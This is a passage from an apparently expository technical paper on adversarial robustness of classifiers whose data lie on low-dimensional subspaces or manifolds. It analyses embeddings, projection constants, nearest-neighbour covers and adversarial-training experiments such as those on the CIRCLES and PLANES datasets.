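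No classifier can avoid the factor of 8 in the spread embedding, because raising a whole block by ε produces another valid data point, whose latent value is larger by 8ε. This perturbation is on-manifold, meaning it stays within V, so a classifier cannot tell from the input that it was perturbed.

For other ℓp norms, the factor in the spread embedding is (d/k)^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 64^(1/2 − 1/p) here. It equals 8 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/8 for ℓ1, so spreading a signal of fixed length over more coordinates weakens an ℓ1 adversary as much as it strengthens an ℓ∞ one.

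### What the spread embedding does to the Gaussian bound

The Gaussian theorem of Schmidt and colleagues shows that robust learning needs order ε²√d examples when the data fill all d dimensions. The effect on sample size below is derived from that theorem but is not a result of theirs.

Let the latent vector follow their model in k dimensions: z = yθ + noise, where θ has length √k and the noise has standard deviation of at most k^(1/4)/32. In the sparse embedding, the learner faces their problem with k in place of d, and 64ε²√k examples suffice for a robust risk of 1%. In the spread embedding, the adversary can shift the latent values by any vector whose entries are at most ε√(d/k) in size, and can do nothing else to a classifier that reads only those values. The budget in the bound is therefore ε√(d/k), and the sufficient number of examples becomes

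64·(ε²d/k)·√k = 64ε²d/√k.

The lower bound changes in the same way, from order ε²√k/log k to order ε²d/(√k·log k). It holds for every learner because the adversary can produce all of these shifts without leaving V. The learner does not need to be given the blocks, because the averaging classifier is a combination of training inputs and so has equal weights within each block.

The theorem applies when the effective budget lies between ¼k^(−1/4) and ¼. For the spread embedding this means

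¼·k^(1/4)/√d ≤ ε ≤ ¼·√(k/d),

which is 1/64 ≤ ε ≤ 1/32 for k = 16 and d = 1,024. The sufficient number of examples rises from 4 to 16 over this range. In the sparse embedding, the corresponding range is 1/8 ≤ ε ≤ 1/4, and for any smaller budget one example is enough. The two ranges do not overlap here, so although the formulas differ by a factor of d/k = 64, no single budget produces that ratio.

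The theorem requires an effective budget of at most ¼, so within its range the sufficient number of examples is at most 4√k for any d. Increasing the ambient dimension strengthens the adversary but does not change the number of quantities to estimate. With ε fixed at 1/64 and k = 16, the bound is 4 examples at d = 1,024 and 16 at d = 4,096. At d = 65,536 the adversary can shift every latent value by 1. If the entries of θ are all +1 or −1, the adversary can then move both class centres to the origin, so no amount of data helps.

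The constants are as loose as in the original theorem, so the derivation establishes how the bounds scale and little about actual sample sizes.

### When orthogonal projection is the wrong read-out

A linear read-out is a linear map that recovers the latent values from every data point. When d exceeds k, there are many such maps because they only need to agree on V. Orthogonal projection is the best one against an ℓ2 adversary but can be a poor choice against an ℓ∞ adversary.

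Suppose each input is x = zu, where u is a unit vector in 1,024 dimensions whose first entry is 0.8 and whose other 1,023 entries are each about 0.0188. Orthogonal projection recovers z as ⟨u, x⟩, and an ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can change this value by up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of u, which is 0.8 + 1,023 × 0.0188, or about 20. If the learner instead divides the first coordinate by 0.8 and ignores the rest, the adversary can change the result by at most 1.25ε. No other way of recovering z does better, because the perturbation 1.25εu is within the budget and turns the input into the data point whose latent value is larger by 1.25ε.

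So the small entries of u contribute nearly all of the twentyfold amplification, entirely through off-manifold perturbations that a better read-out would not respond to. A linear classifier can always avoid this contribution. For any given norm, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in functional analysis, guarantees that any linear score on V extends to the whole input space without becoming more sensitive to perturbations, so the adversary gains nothing from the off-manifold directions.

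Adversarial training of a linear classifier, which amounts to orthogonal projection against an ℓ2 adversary, also finds such an extension against an ℓ∞ adversary. With the ℓ∞ adversary, the penalty in the worst-case loss is ε‖w‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₂. If the training inputs lie in V, then among all weight vectors that give them the same scores, the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm has the lowest loss. In the example, that vector uses only the first coordinate.

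A nonlinear classifier may need all k latent values at once, and a single read-out cannot always be optimal for all of them. The simplest case is the plane of triples that sum to zero. Subtracting the mean projects any triple onto this plane and turns the perturbation (1, 1, −1) into (2/3, 2/3, −4/3), whose largest entry in absolute value is 4/3. No other projection onto the plane has a smaller worst case. *Hyperplanes of finite-dimensional normed spaces with the maximal relative projection constant* (Kobos, 2014) gives the general value for d-tuples that sum to zero, 2 − 2/d. Bohnenblust showed that this is the worst possible value for any subspace of codimension 1.

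For subspaces of any codimension, there is a theorem by Kadec and Snobar from 1971. Here a projection onto V is any linear map Q that sends every input into V and leaves the points of V fixed, whether or not it is orthogonal. The norm of Q is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a perturbation, with both sizes in the adversary's own norm. The theorem states that

for every k-dimensional V and every norm, some projection onto V has norm at most √k.

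The ambient dimension does not appear in the theorem's bound. In the example with the direction u, where k = 1, the theorem guarantees a projection that never increases the largest entry of a perturbation. One such projection divides the first coordinate by 0.8 and multiplies u by the result. Orthogonal projection can increase the largest entry by a factor of 16. The theorem also covers the norm max(|a − b|, |b|). Setting b to zero can double this norm, but sending (a, b) to (a − b, 0) never increases it and still keeps points on the horizontal axis fixed.

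The argument behind the ℓ2 projection lemma still works, but with a larger budget, because Q maps a perturbation of size ε to one in V of size at most √k·ε. For any classifier f on V, the robust risk of f(Qx) at budget ε is therefore at most the robust risk of f at budget √k·ε against an adversary confined to V. Any sample bound for the k-dimensional problem at the larger budget also holds for the d-dimensional problem at budget ε. For k = 20, the budget grows by a factor of about 4.5 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

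The theorem limits only what the adversary gains by leaving V. In the spread embedding, the best projection replaces each block by its average and has norm 1, so the adversary gains nothing by leaving V. It can still shift each latent value by 8ε inside V. When Schmidt and colleagues' bound brings d back into the sample cost, it does so through on-manifold perturbations.

The factor √k is close to the best possible. Szarek and Tomczak-Jaegermann (2008), in *On the nontrivial projection problem*, cite an improvement to √k − c/√k and an infinite-dimensional space, constructed by Pisier, in which every projection of finite rank has norm at least a constant times the square root of its rank. The ℓ∞ norm is already as bad as any other. Kobos (2025), in *Spaces with the maximal projection constant revisited*, recalls that every finite-dimensional normed space has an exact copy inside ℓ∞, and that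 the smallest projection norm is largest there. He also reviews the sharper bound

(2/(k + 1))·(1 + ((k − 1)/2)·√(k + 2)),

which is 3.86 instead of 4 for k = 16. König and Tomczak-Jaegermann published it in 1994 with a proof that turned out to be wrong, and Deręgowska and Lewandowska proved it in 2023. Subspaces that attain the bound are known for k = 2, 3, 7 and 23. For k = 7, there is one in just 28 dimensions on which every projection enlarges some ℓ∞ perturbation by a factor of at least 2.5.

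These lower limits apply only to linear read-outs. If the classes in V are at least 2γ apart in the adversary's norm, a classifier that assigns each perturbed input to the nearest class withstands every perturbation smaller than γ, without any factor of √k. But building this classifier requires locating the classes, which can take far more data than finding V.

### Attacks on a few coordinates

Some adversaries change only a few coordinates but can set them to any value, as a sticker on a sign or a faulty sensor might. No linear read-out withstands such changes. If the classifier averages the copied embedding's 64 copies, changing one copy by 64t moves the average by t, and the adversary can make t as large as it likes. Restricting values to between 0 and 1, as with pixels, limits the shift from one changed copy to 1/64, but 32 changed copies can still move the average by up to 1/2.

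The median withstands much more. It is the midpoint between the 32nd and 33rd of the 64 copies in sorted order. If the adversary changes at most 31 copies, the other 33 still agree and occupy both middle positions, however extreme the changed values are, so the median equals the latent value exactly. With 32 changes, the adversary can give half the copies a different value from the other half, and no method can tell which half is genuine.

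The median does slightly worse than the average against some other adversaries. An ℓ∞ adversary can still shift it by only ε, but an ℓ2 adversary can move 33 copies together and shift it by ε/√33, or about 0.17ε, compared with 0.125ε for the average. If each copy has independent Gaussian noise, the median's standard deviation is about 25% larger than the average's. With noise of standard deviation σ, an adversary that changes 6 copies typically shifts the median by about 0.13σ, no matter how large the changes are.

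The median, multiplied by 8, also works for the spread embedding, but in the sparse embedding an adversary can replace a latent value by changing one coordinate. Spreading the signal therefore protects against this adversary, although it helps an ℓ∞ adversary.

The same holds for subspaces without exact copies. Suppose every nonzero vector in V has at least m nonzero entries. Two different data points then differ in at least m coordinates, so if the adversary changes fewer than m/2, the original is the only data point that differs from the perturbed input in fewer than m/2 coordinates. High codimension helps here, because a subspace in general position has m = d − k + 1, the highest possible value. For d = 1,024 and k = 16, this allows 504 changed coordinates. However, this is a limit for noise-free data, since even slight noise rules out exact agreement, and finding the matching data point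 can require a long search. It therefore doesn't show how many changes a practical classifier would withstand. Rounding in Schmidt and colleagues' binary model is another nonlinear step that succeeds where linear classifiers need far more data.

### Noise and the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Noise in the individual coordinates makes sparse read-outs less attractive, because they give up the averaging that cancels it. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, work with a model in which this trade-off has an exact form. Two equally likely classes have centres μ and −μ and Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. For a linear classifier sign⟨w, x⟩ and an adversary with budget ε in any norm,

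robust risk = Φ( −(⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖_*) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. It is the ℓ1 norm of w for an ℓ∞ adversary, while for independent noise of equal size the denominator is proportional to the ℓ2 norm of w. Sparse weights keep the ℓ1 norm down, and evenly spread weights keep the noise down.

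Take the direction u from before, with μ = 3u and noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The robust risks against an ℓ∞ adversary are:

| Weights | ε = 0 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection (w = u) | 0.13% | 0.8% | 16% |
| First coordinate only | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Best possible | 0.13% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

A classifier that uses only the first coordinate loses some accuracy without an attack, but is nearly optimal once ε reaches 0.1, because that coordinate carries most of the signal. If the first entry of u were 0.1 instead of 0.8, a read-out from that coordinate would multiply its noise by 10, and the classifier would err on 38% of inputs even without an attack. Kadec–Snobar projections can also amplify noise in this way. Among all projections onto V, the orthogonal one lets through the least noise of this kind, so another projection is better only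 if its gain in robustness outweighs the added noise.

The best possible weights come from a result by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal that Dan and colleagues restate. The adversary shifts the centre μ by the allowed vector z that brings it closest to the origin, and shifts −μ by the opposite vector. The best robust classifier is the best ordinary classifier for the shifted classes. Dan and colleagues define the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as the distance that remains between the centres, in units of the noise:

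AdvSNR = 2·min √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)), over all z of size at most ε.

The lowest achievable robust risk is Φ(−AdvSNR/2). With no adversary, AdvSNR is the usual signal-to-noise ratio. For independent unit noise and an ℓ2 budget ε below ‖μ‖, AdvSNR is 2(‖μ‖ − ε). With an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary moves each entry of μ towards zero by ε, and entries smaller than ε become zero. The small entries of μ in the table are about 0.056. At ε = 0.03, the best classifier still uses them, with reduced weight. At ε = 0.1, they become zero and the best classifier uses only the first coordinate.

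Two problems can be equally easy without an adversary and completely different with one. In Dan and colleagues' example, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, the ℓ∞ budget is 6/√d, and the class centre is either

- (6/√d, …, 6/√d), or
- (6, 0, …, 0).

The spread and sparse embeddings of one latent value give two centres of length 6, with noise added in all d coordinates. The lowest standard risk is about one in a billion for each centre. An adversary with budget 6/√d can erase the spread centre entirely, which makes every classifier err half the time, but it can shorten the sparse centre by only 6/√d. At d = 1,024 the budget is 0.19, and the lowest robust risk for the sparse centre is about three in a billion.

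To learn the classifier from data, Dan and colleagues estimate μ and Σ from the sample, compute the best shift z for the estimates, and use the resulting weights. With r for AdvSNR, the excess of this classifier's robust risk over the lowest possible is at most of order

e^(−r²/8)·r·d/n.

The worst case among problems with the same r has a proven lower bound of order e^(−r²/8)·d/n, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The factor d/n also appears without an adversary, so for a given norm and budget the adversary affects the rate only by reducing r. The effect can still be large. With unit noise, ‖μ‖ = 4 and an ℓ2 budget of 2, r falls from 8 to 4, and the exponential factor grows about 400-fold.

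The averaging classifier does not achieve this rate, because its weights approach μ rather than the shifted centre. In a 50-dimensional simulation with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, Dan and colleagues set every entry of μ to 0.1 except the first, which was larger, and used up to 12,800 examples. The excess risk of averaging levelled off above zero, while their estimator's excess risk kept falling. When the first entry is 0.6, the formula for linear classifiers gives a limiting robust risk of 37% for averaging, compared with the lowest possible 31%.

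Dan and colleagues assume noise in all d dimensions, but their theorem allows any closed, symmetric, convex set of perturbations, so it can be applied inside a subspace. If the Gaussian classes lie in a k-dimensional subspace V, the relevant set is the allowed perturbations that stay in V. The estimator then works in k dimensions, and by the Hahn–Banach theorem its weights extend to the full input space with no loss of robustness. The excess risk therefore falls in proportion to k/n in every norm, and d can enter only through r. The Gaussian bound of Schmidt and colleagues has √k instead because they fix a target of 1% for classes that are far apart, whereas k/n describes how quickly the excess risk vanishes as n grows.

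Suppose the 16 latent values have class means of 1, independent noise of standard deviation 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/16. In the sparse embedding, the adversary reduces each mean to 15/16, so r is 7.5 and the lowest robust risk is 0.009%. In the spread embedding, the adversary reduces each mean to 1/2, so r is 4 and the lowest robust risk is 2.3%. Both embeddings have the same k/n, but the exponential factor is about 150 times as large in the spread embedding, and the number of examples needed for a given excess risk rises roughly in proportion.

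## Curved data manifolds and the number of samples needed to cover them

When classes are curved manifolds, a learner must find out where the manifolds lie to assign each input to the nearest class. The most direct way is to have a training example near every point on them. The number of examples this takes is exponential in the intrinsic dimension k but does not depend on the ambient dimension d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. They also argued that adversarial training needs far more examples, and that high codimension worsens the problem. Their codimension results are geometrically correct, but they apply only when the learner trains at exactly the perturbation budget it will face.

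### The decision axis and the tube

Suppose each class has its own k-dimensional manifold and no two manifolds meet. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the decision axis as the set of points in the input space that are equally close to two classes and no closer to any other. For two classes on concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, the decision axis in the ℓ2 norm is the circle of radius 2.

Let γ be the smallest distance from the decision axis to the data. It equals half the smallest distance between two classes, because two classes touched by a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, and the midpoint of the closest pair of points from different classes lies on the axis. For the two circles, γ = 1.

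The tube of radius ε contains every point within distance ε of the data, which are all the points the adversary can reach. A classifier that is correct on the whole tube has zero robust risk for any distribution of inputs on the manifolds. Such a classifier exists whenever ε < γ. When ε > γ, the tubes of different classes overlap.

### Why a cover is enough for the nearest-neighbour rule

A δ-cover is a finite set of points such that every point of the data manifold lies within δ of one of them. The theorem is that if the training examples form a δ-cover with

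δ < 2(γ − ε),

the nearest-neighbour rule is correct on the whole tube. To prove it, let m be the original input and q the perturbed one, so that q is within ε of m.

- Some training example x lies within δ of m. It has the same class as m, because other classes are at least 2γ away. By the triangle inequality, x is within ε + δ of q.
- Every example of another class is at least 2γ from m, and so at least 2γ − ε from q.
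- The example x is therefore closer to q than any wrong one if ε + δ < 2γ − ε, which is the condition above.

With γ = 1, a cover with δ just under 1 suffices for a budget of 0.5, and one with δ just under 0.2 for a budget of 0.9. The proof works in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, provided the rule measures distance in the adversary's norm. (The paper allows any p > 0, but the triangle inequality fails below 1.)

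Off-manifold directions do no harm because the nearest-neighbor rule makes a prediction at every point, including points off the manifold. If the manifold is flat, a perpendicular perturbation adds the same amount to the squared distance to every example on it, so the nearest example stays the same. When examples are dense, the region of points closest to a given example, called its Voronoi cell, is narrow along the manifold and long in the directions perpendicular to it.

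To count the examples, take a flat k-dimensional cube of side L and place them on a grid with spacing 2δ/√k. The centre of each grid cell is then exactly δ from its corners, and the grid has about

(√k·L / 2δ)^k

points. A square of side 20 (k = 2) needs about 200 points for δ = 1, whether it sits in 3 dimensions or in 3,072. A 10-dimensional cube of the same side needs about 10¹⁵.

The ambient dimension can still affect the number of samples needed through γ. A fixed ℓ∞ budget uses up eight times as much of γ in the spread embedding as in the sparse one.

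### How the decision axis changes with the norm

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the effect of the norm with two concentric spheres in d dimensions. With radii 1 and 3, the ℓ2 decision axis is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so they place a cube of half-width Δ on top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer one:

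(d − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9.

The centre of this cube is on the ℓ∞ decision axis, and its ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere is only Δ, which is 0.93 for d = 2, 0.26 for d = 100 and 0.05 for d = 3,072. At d = 3,072, an ℓ2 adversary can therefore fool a classifier that follows the ℓ∞ axis with a perturbation of about 0.05, a twentieth of what a classifier that follows the sphere of radius 2 withstands. Networks that they trained with a robust ℓ∞ loss also became easier to fool in ℓ2 as d grew. They use this to explain why a well-known ℓ∞-trained MNIST network falls to 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which other researchers had attributed to overfitting.

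They conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in every norm, but their example of the spheres does not prove this. In ℓ∞, the spheres are 2/√d apart, so no boundary can withstand a budget above 1/√d at every input. The sphere of radius 2 reaches this limit, so its worst-case robustness is optimal in both norms. The example shows that a boundary chosen for ℓ∞ can be less robust in ℓ2 than it could be.

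The same spheres give a lower bound on network size. A network of piecewise linear units has a decision boundary made of flat pieces, and a robust boundary must fit between the two tubes. For the circles of radius 1 and 3, the boundary needs at least 3 line segments without an adversary, 8 at ε = 0.9 and 23 at ε = 0.99. For spheres, the number of linear regions must grow exponentially with d as ε approaches γ. A sphere in d dimensions has intrinsic dimension k = d − 1, so the number also grows exponentially with k, while the codimension stays at 1.

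### Random and noisy examples

Training sets are rarely grids. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, worked out how well random points cover. For n points drawn uniformly from a smooth closed manifold of k-dimensional volume A, the smallest δ for which they form a δ-cover is given for large n by

δ^k ≈ (A/v_k)·(log n)/n,

where v_k is the volume of the k-dimensional unit ball. A random cover therefore takes of order δ^(−k)·log(1/δ) points. No arrangement of points can do better than order δ^(−k), and Breger, Ehler and Gräf (2016), in *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius*, show that certain designed point sets reach it. Random sampling thus costs an extra logarithm. For the square of side 20 with δ = 1, the leading term gives about 860 random points, compared with 200 on a grid.

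A cover has to include the rarest inputs, and random sampling may need a very large number of samples to find them. In one of Reznikov and Saff's examples, the set is an interval plus a single isolated point with probability zero, and no number of samples covers it. Proofs such as the one in *On topology estimation of submanifolds in Riemannian manifolds by random points* (2025) cover the manifold with small balls and calculate how many samples are needed to put at least one point in each. The least probable balls tend to need the most samples.

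Robust risk can be low without a full cover, because rare inputs hardly affect it. The proof for the nearest-neighbour rule needs only one training example within δ of the input under attack. The robust risk is therefore at most the probability that a random input has no example within δ. On the square with δ = 1, away from the edges, this probability is about e^(−nπ/400) for n random examples, which falls to 1% at roughly n = 590.

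There is also a bound for any distribution on the manifold. Divide the manifold into N cells, each of diameter at most δ. A cell of probability p contributes to the risk only if the test input falls in it and all n training examples miss it, which has probability p(1 − p)^n. This is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, so

expected robust risk ≤ N/(en).

The square divides into 800 cells of diameter 1, so about 29,000 examples guarantee 1% in the worst case. The bound does not contain d, and it holds however the data are spread over the manifold.

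Noise off the manifold makes the required cover depend on the ambient dimension d again. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that if every training example is within τ of its manifold, a cover with δ ≤ 2(γ − ε) − τ is enough. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has length τ ≈ σ√d, so this condition eventually fails as d grows with σ fixed.

A direct calculation gives a milder loss. Take a noise-free input with many training examples of its own class nearby and one wrong example directly opposite, at distance 2γ before noise. High-dimensional noise is almost perpendicular to everything else, so the squared distances are about τ² to the right examples and 4γ² + τ² to the wrong one. If the adversary moves the input straight towards the wrong example, that example becomes the nearest after a distance of about

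γ / √(1 + τ²/4γ²).

With γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, this value is 0.96 for CIFAR-10-sized inputs and 0.46 for ImageNet-sized inputs. Adding more examples of the right class hardly helps, because their noise is also perpendicular to the move.

### Adversarial training as a collection of balls

To compare adversarial training with the nearest-neighbour rule, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a learner that is guaranteed to be correct within distance γ of every training example, with no guarantee elsewhere. By the triangle inequality, this learner is correct on the whole tube if the examples form a cover with δ ≤ γ − ε. The nearest-neighbour rule allows twice this δ, and halving δ multiplies the size of a k-dimensional cover by about 2^k.

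These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so the paper looks for a case where it can compute the exact requirements. It takes two parallel k-dimensional flats at distance 2, for which γ = 1. By Pythagoras, a point of the tube is at most √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest example of its own class. For the nearest-neighbour rule this must not exceed 2 − ε, the closest that a wrong example can be. For the ball-based learner it must not exceed 1. The largest permitted values of δ are therefore

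- 2√(1 − ε) for the nearest-neighbour rule;
- √(1 − ε²) for the ball-based learner.

Their ratio is 2/√(1 + ε), so the ball-based learner needs about (4/(1 + ε))^(k/2) times as many examples, which is at least 2^(k/2) for every ε below 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 2.7 for k = 2 and 18,000 for k = 20. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, give only the gap's order of growth, because the constants in covering estimates may not cancel exactly.

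The gap between the sample counts for the nearest-neighbour rule and the ball-based learner depends on k but not on codimension, so it is the same for two flats in k + 1 dimensions as for two flats in a million dimensions. The nearest-neighbour count is for a complete classifier, whereas the ball-based learner's count is for a guarantee that holds only inside the balls and assumes the worst possible labels outside them. A learner that kept this guarantee and used the nearest neighbour elsewhere would need no more examples than the nearest-neighbour rule.

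If the data fill the whole space, the intrinsic dimension k equals the ambient dimension d, and the exponent is unavoidably large for ball-based training. In this case, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* proves that adversarial training converges using up to 1/ε^(3d) samples, more than the heuristic estimate of order log(1/ε)/ε^d.

### How much of the tube the balls fill

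Codimension enters through two results about volume in the ℓ2 norm. Consider a flat piece of data with k-dimensional volume A. At each of its points, the tube extends in d − k perpendicular directions, so its volume is at least A·v_(d−k)·ε^(d−k). The n balls of radius ε around the training examples have a total volume of at most n·v_d·ε^d. Dividing, the balls fill at most a share

(v_d/v_(d−k))·nε^k/A ≈ (2π/(d − k))^(k/2)·nε^k/A

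of the tube. With n fixed, this share goes to zero as the codimension grows. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state the bound for curved manifolds too, as long as the tube does not run into itself.

For k = 2, the ratio v_d/v_(d−2) is exactly 2π/d. The radius-1 balls around the 200 grid points that cover the square of side 20 therefore fill at most π/d of the square's radius-1 tube, which is about 0.6% for d = 502 and 0.1% for d = 3,072.

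Turning the bound around gives the second result. To fill the radius-1 tube with balls of radius 1 takes at least

400·d/2π ≈ 64d

balls, which is about 196,000 for d = 3,072. For general k, the number grows at least like (d − k)^(k/2), a polynomial in d whose degree rises with k. The paper compares this with the √d of Schmidt and colleagues, but the two bounds concern different things. Schmidt and colleagues limit what any learner can infer from the data, whereas this is a count of balls.

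### When the training radius exceeds the budget

In these volume results, the balls have the same radius as the tube. Suppose instead that the learner guarantees the correct label within a radius r of each example and the adversary's budget ε is smaller than r. On a flat, Pythagoras shows that the balls contain the whole tube whenever

δ ≤ √(r² − ε²).

There is no d in this condition. For r = 1 and the square of side 20:

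| Budget ε | Largest δ | Grid points needed, for any d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | about 270 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | about 1,050 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | about 10,000 |
| 1 | 0 | no finite number |

At ε = r, a point on the surface of the tube is within distance r of only one point of the square, the one directly below it, so balls centred on a finite sample of data cannot cover the whole tube. The 64d balls in the volume bound can be centred anywhere. When r exceeds ε, the volume bound weakens by a factor of (ε/r)^d, and at ε = 0.9 and d = 100 the bound is less than one ball.

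Equal radii matter so much because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional tube is near its surface. The share of the tube within distance tε of the data is t^(d−k). In codimension 500, half the volume lies beyond 99.86% of the radius, and at that distance a ball of radius ε extends only 0.053ε sideways from its centre.

Adversarial training often sets the training radius equal to the test budget. Training at a slightly larger radius solves the problem with equal radii, as long as that radius stays below γ. With r = 1.1ε, a cover with δ = 0.46ε is enough in any codimension. As ε approaches γ, there is less room to enlarge the radius, and the required δ goes to zero for the nearest-neighbour rule as well. Linear classifiers have the same difficulty when the budget equals the margin.

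The share of the tube's volume that a classifier gets wrong is also a poor measure of its robust risk. In codimension 500, a classifier that errs everywhere farther than 0.99ε from the data is wrong on 99.3% of the tube's volume, but it is correct under every perturbation of size up to 0.99ε. Another classifier could err only on a thin sheet parallel to the data at distance ε/2. It would be wrong on almost none of the volume, but its robust risk would be 100% because the adversary can reach the sheet from every input.

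Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, defines the escape set as the points of the data manifold from which an allowed perturbation reaches the decision boundary. Huang measures this set by the probability that a data point falls in it, rather than by its volume. Whether a particular attack finds the perturbation is a separate question in this theory. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that proofs of unavoidable adversarial examples assume that each class spreads smoothly over a high-dimensional space. These proofs do not apply if the classes occupy small regions, and robust classifiers may then exist if the regions are far enough apart. An earlier paper, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, makes a similar objection to the model of Schmidt and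 colleagues.

*Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the volume of tubes around a network's decision boundary, instead of tubes around the data, and uses this bound to derive how likely an input is to lie close to the boundary. The derivation needs inputs spread over the ambient space. A manifold with k < d has zero volume, so all of it could lie inside a boundary tube of tiny volume.

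### Circles and planes in up to 500 extra dimensions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested their theory on two artificial data sets whose codimension they could vary. In both, γ = 1, and the network had one hidden layer of 100 units.

The CIRCLES dataset consists of two circles, of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. The researchers trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them in ℓ2 with FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient of the loss, and BIM, which takes many small steps. Average robustness over 20 training runs fell steadily as the codimension rose. A nearest-neighbour rule classified almost all of the same perturbed points correctly.

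This is a weak test of the nearest-neighbour rule, because the attacks were aimed at the networks. But by Reznikov and Saff's formula, 1,000 random points on the larger circle form a cover with δ of about 0.065, so the nearest-neighbour rule should withstand any attack with a budget up to about 0.97.

They also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the normal space, the set of directions perpendicular to the circle. Almost all the angles were below 20°. The table gives the share below 10°, next to the share for directions chosen at random:

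| Codimension | FGSM perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In codimension 1 and 10, the perturbations point off the manifold far more often than they would by chance. In codimension 500, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the circle, so the 93% is not evidence that the attack is biased toward normal directions. Covers cannot explain why gradient-trained networks err in these directions, because that depends on how the networks are trained.

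PLANES consists of two parallel squares of side 20, set 2 apart. The training examples are the corners of a grid, and the test inputs are the centres of its cells. The three training sets had 450, 1,682 and 6,498 examples, for δ = 1, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. Adversarial training used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack, with an ℓ2 radius of 1.

Robustness to BIM again fell as the codimension rose. Denser training sets helped, but only slightly in high codimension. The nearest-neighbour rule made no errors at any budget below γ, even with the smallest training set. The researchers attribute the difference to the balls' shrinking share of the tube, but the condition comparing r with ε does not support this explanation.

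With 450 examples, each test input is exactly 1 away from the nearest training example. Any perpendicular perturbation takes it outside every ball, so the ball guarantee provides no robustness at these inputs in any codimension. Yet Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later reported that the networks' accuracy, averaged over a range of budgets, was 0.94 in codimension 10 and 0.87 in codimension 500.

With 1,682 examples, balls of radius 1 contain the whole tube up to ε = 0.87, and with 6,498 up to ε = 0.97, again in every codimension. If training had produced correct labels throughout the balls, these networks would have been almost perfectly robust. The small improvement in high codimension suggests that they still made errors inside the balls. The 2018 paper points to a possible cause: in an experiment on a two-dimensional version of PLANES, an adversarially trained network had almost no gradient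 near the data. PGD, the attack used in training, therefore found weaker perturbations than FGSM and BIM, so training may have left errors that PGD could not find.

The nearest-neighbour rule's perfect score is also weak evidence about covers. The training sets have 2·15², 2·29² and 2·57² examples, which suggests that they form the same grid on both squares. If so, each example has another directly opposite it, and the rule's boundary is exactly the plane halfway between the squares. This would be true at any grid spacing, and even with a single pair of opposite examples.

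### Training on Voronoi cells

In their 2019 paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the ball in adversarial training with the Voronoi cell. The attack may move an example to any point that is closer to the example's original position than to any example of another class. The cells fill the space and adapt to the local distance between classes, so the learner does not have to choose a radius. On PLANES, average accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.99 in codimension 10 and from 0.87 to 0.92 in codimension 500. Accuracy still fell by 0.07 between the two codimensions, as it had with balls, so the better-shaped region did not remove the effect of codimension on the trained networks.

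On MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks, the Voronoi-trained network had 76.3% accuracy at ε = 0.4, compared with 2.6% for a standard network trained with balls of radius 0.3. Average accuracy over all budgets was 0.81 for the Voronoi-trained network and 0.67 for the standard one. Much of this difference comes from the radius. When the researchers trained with balls of radius 0.4 for 150 epochs, the average rose to 0.76, although accuracy at budgets up to 0.3 was lower. On CIFAR-10, balls and Voronoi cells both scored 0.29. The researchers tested only FGSM and BIM attacks, so stronger attacks might lower these figures.

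The 2018 paper also tested the nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST. Under a BIM attack aimed at the adversarially trained network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the rule classified 78% of the images correctly and the network 0%. The researchers also designed an attack on the nearest-neighbour rule, which moved each image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes. This attack fooled the rule but not the network, and many of the resulting images had begun to look like digits of the new class.

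## Learners whose guarantees depend on the doubling dimension

The nearest-neighbour rule needs a number of labelled examples exponential in the intrinsic dimension k. Two other approaches, which both measure dimension by counting balls, need far fewer labels. One takes an accurate classifier and makes it robust by voting inside small cells. Its guarantee depends on the dimension of the data, but it covers only perturbations much smaller than the gap between the classes. The other, tolerant robust learning, gives up very little of the perturbation budget, but its known sample bounds grow with the ambient dimension d.

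### Counting half-size balls

The doubling dimension D of a set is log₂ M, where M is the smallest number such that M balls of radius r/2 can cover any ball of radius r in the set, for every r. On a line, a ball is an interval, and two intervals of half the length cover it, so D = 1. In the plane, covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, so D = log₂ 7, or about 2.8. Under the ℓ∞ distance, balls in the plane are squares, and four squares of half the side length cover each one, so D = 2.

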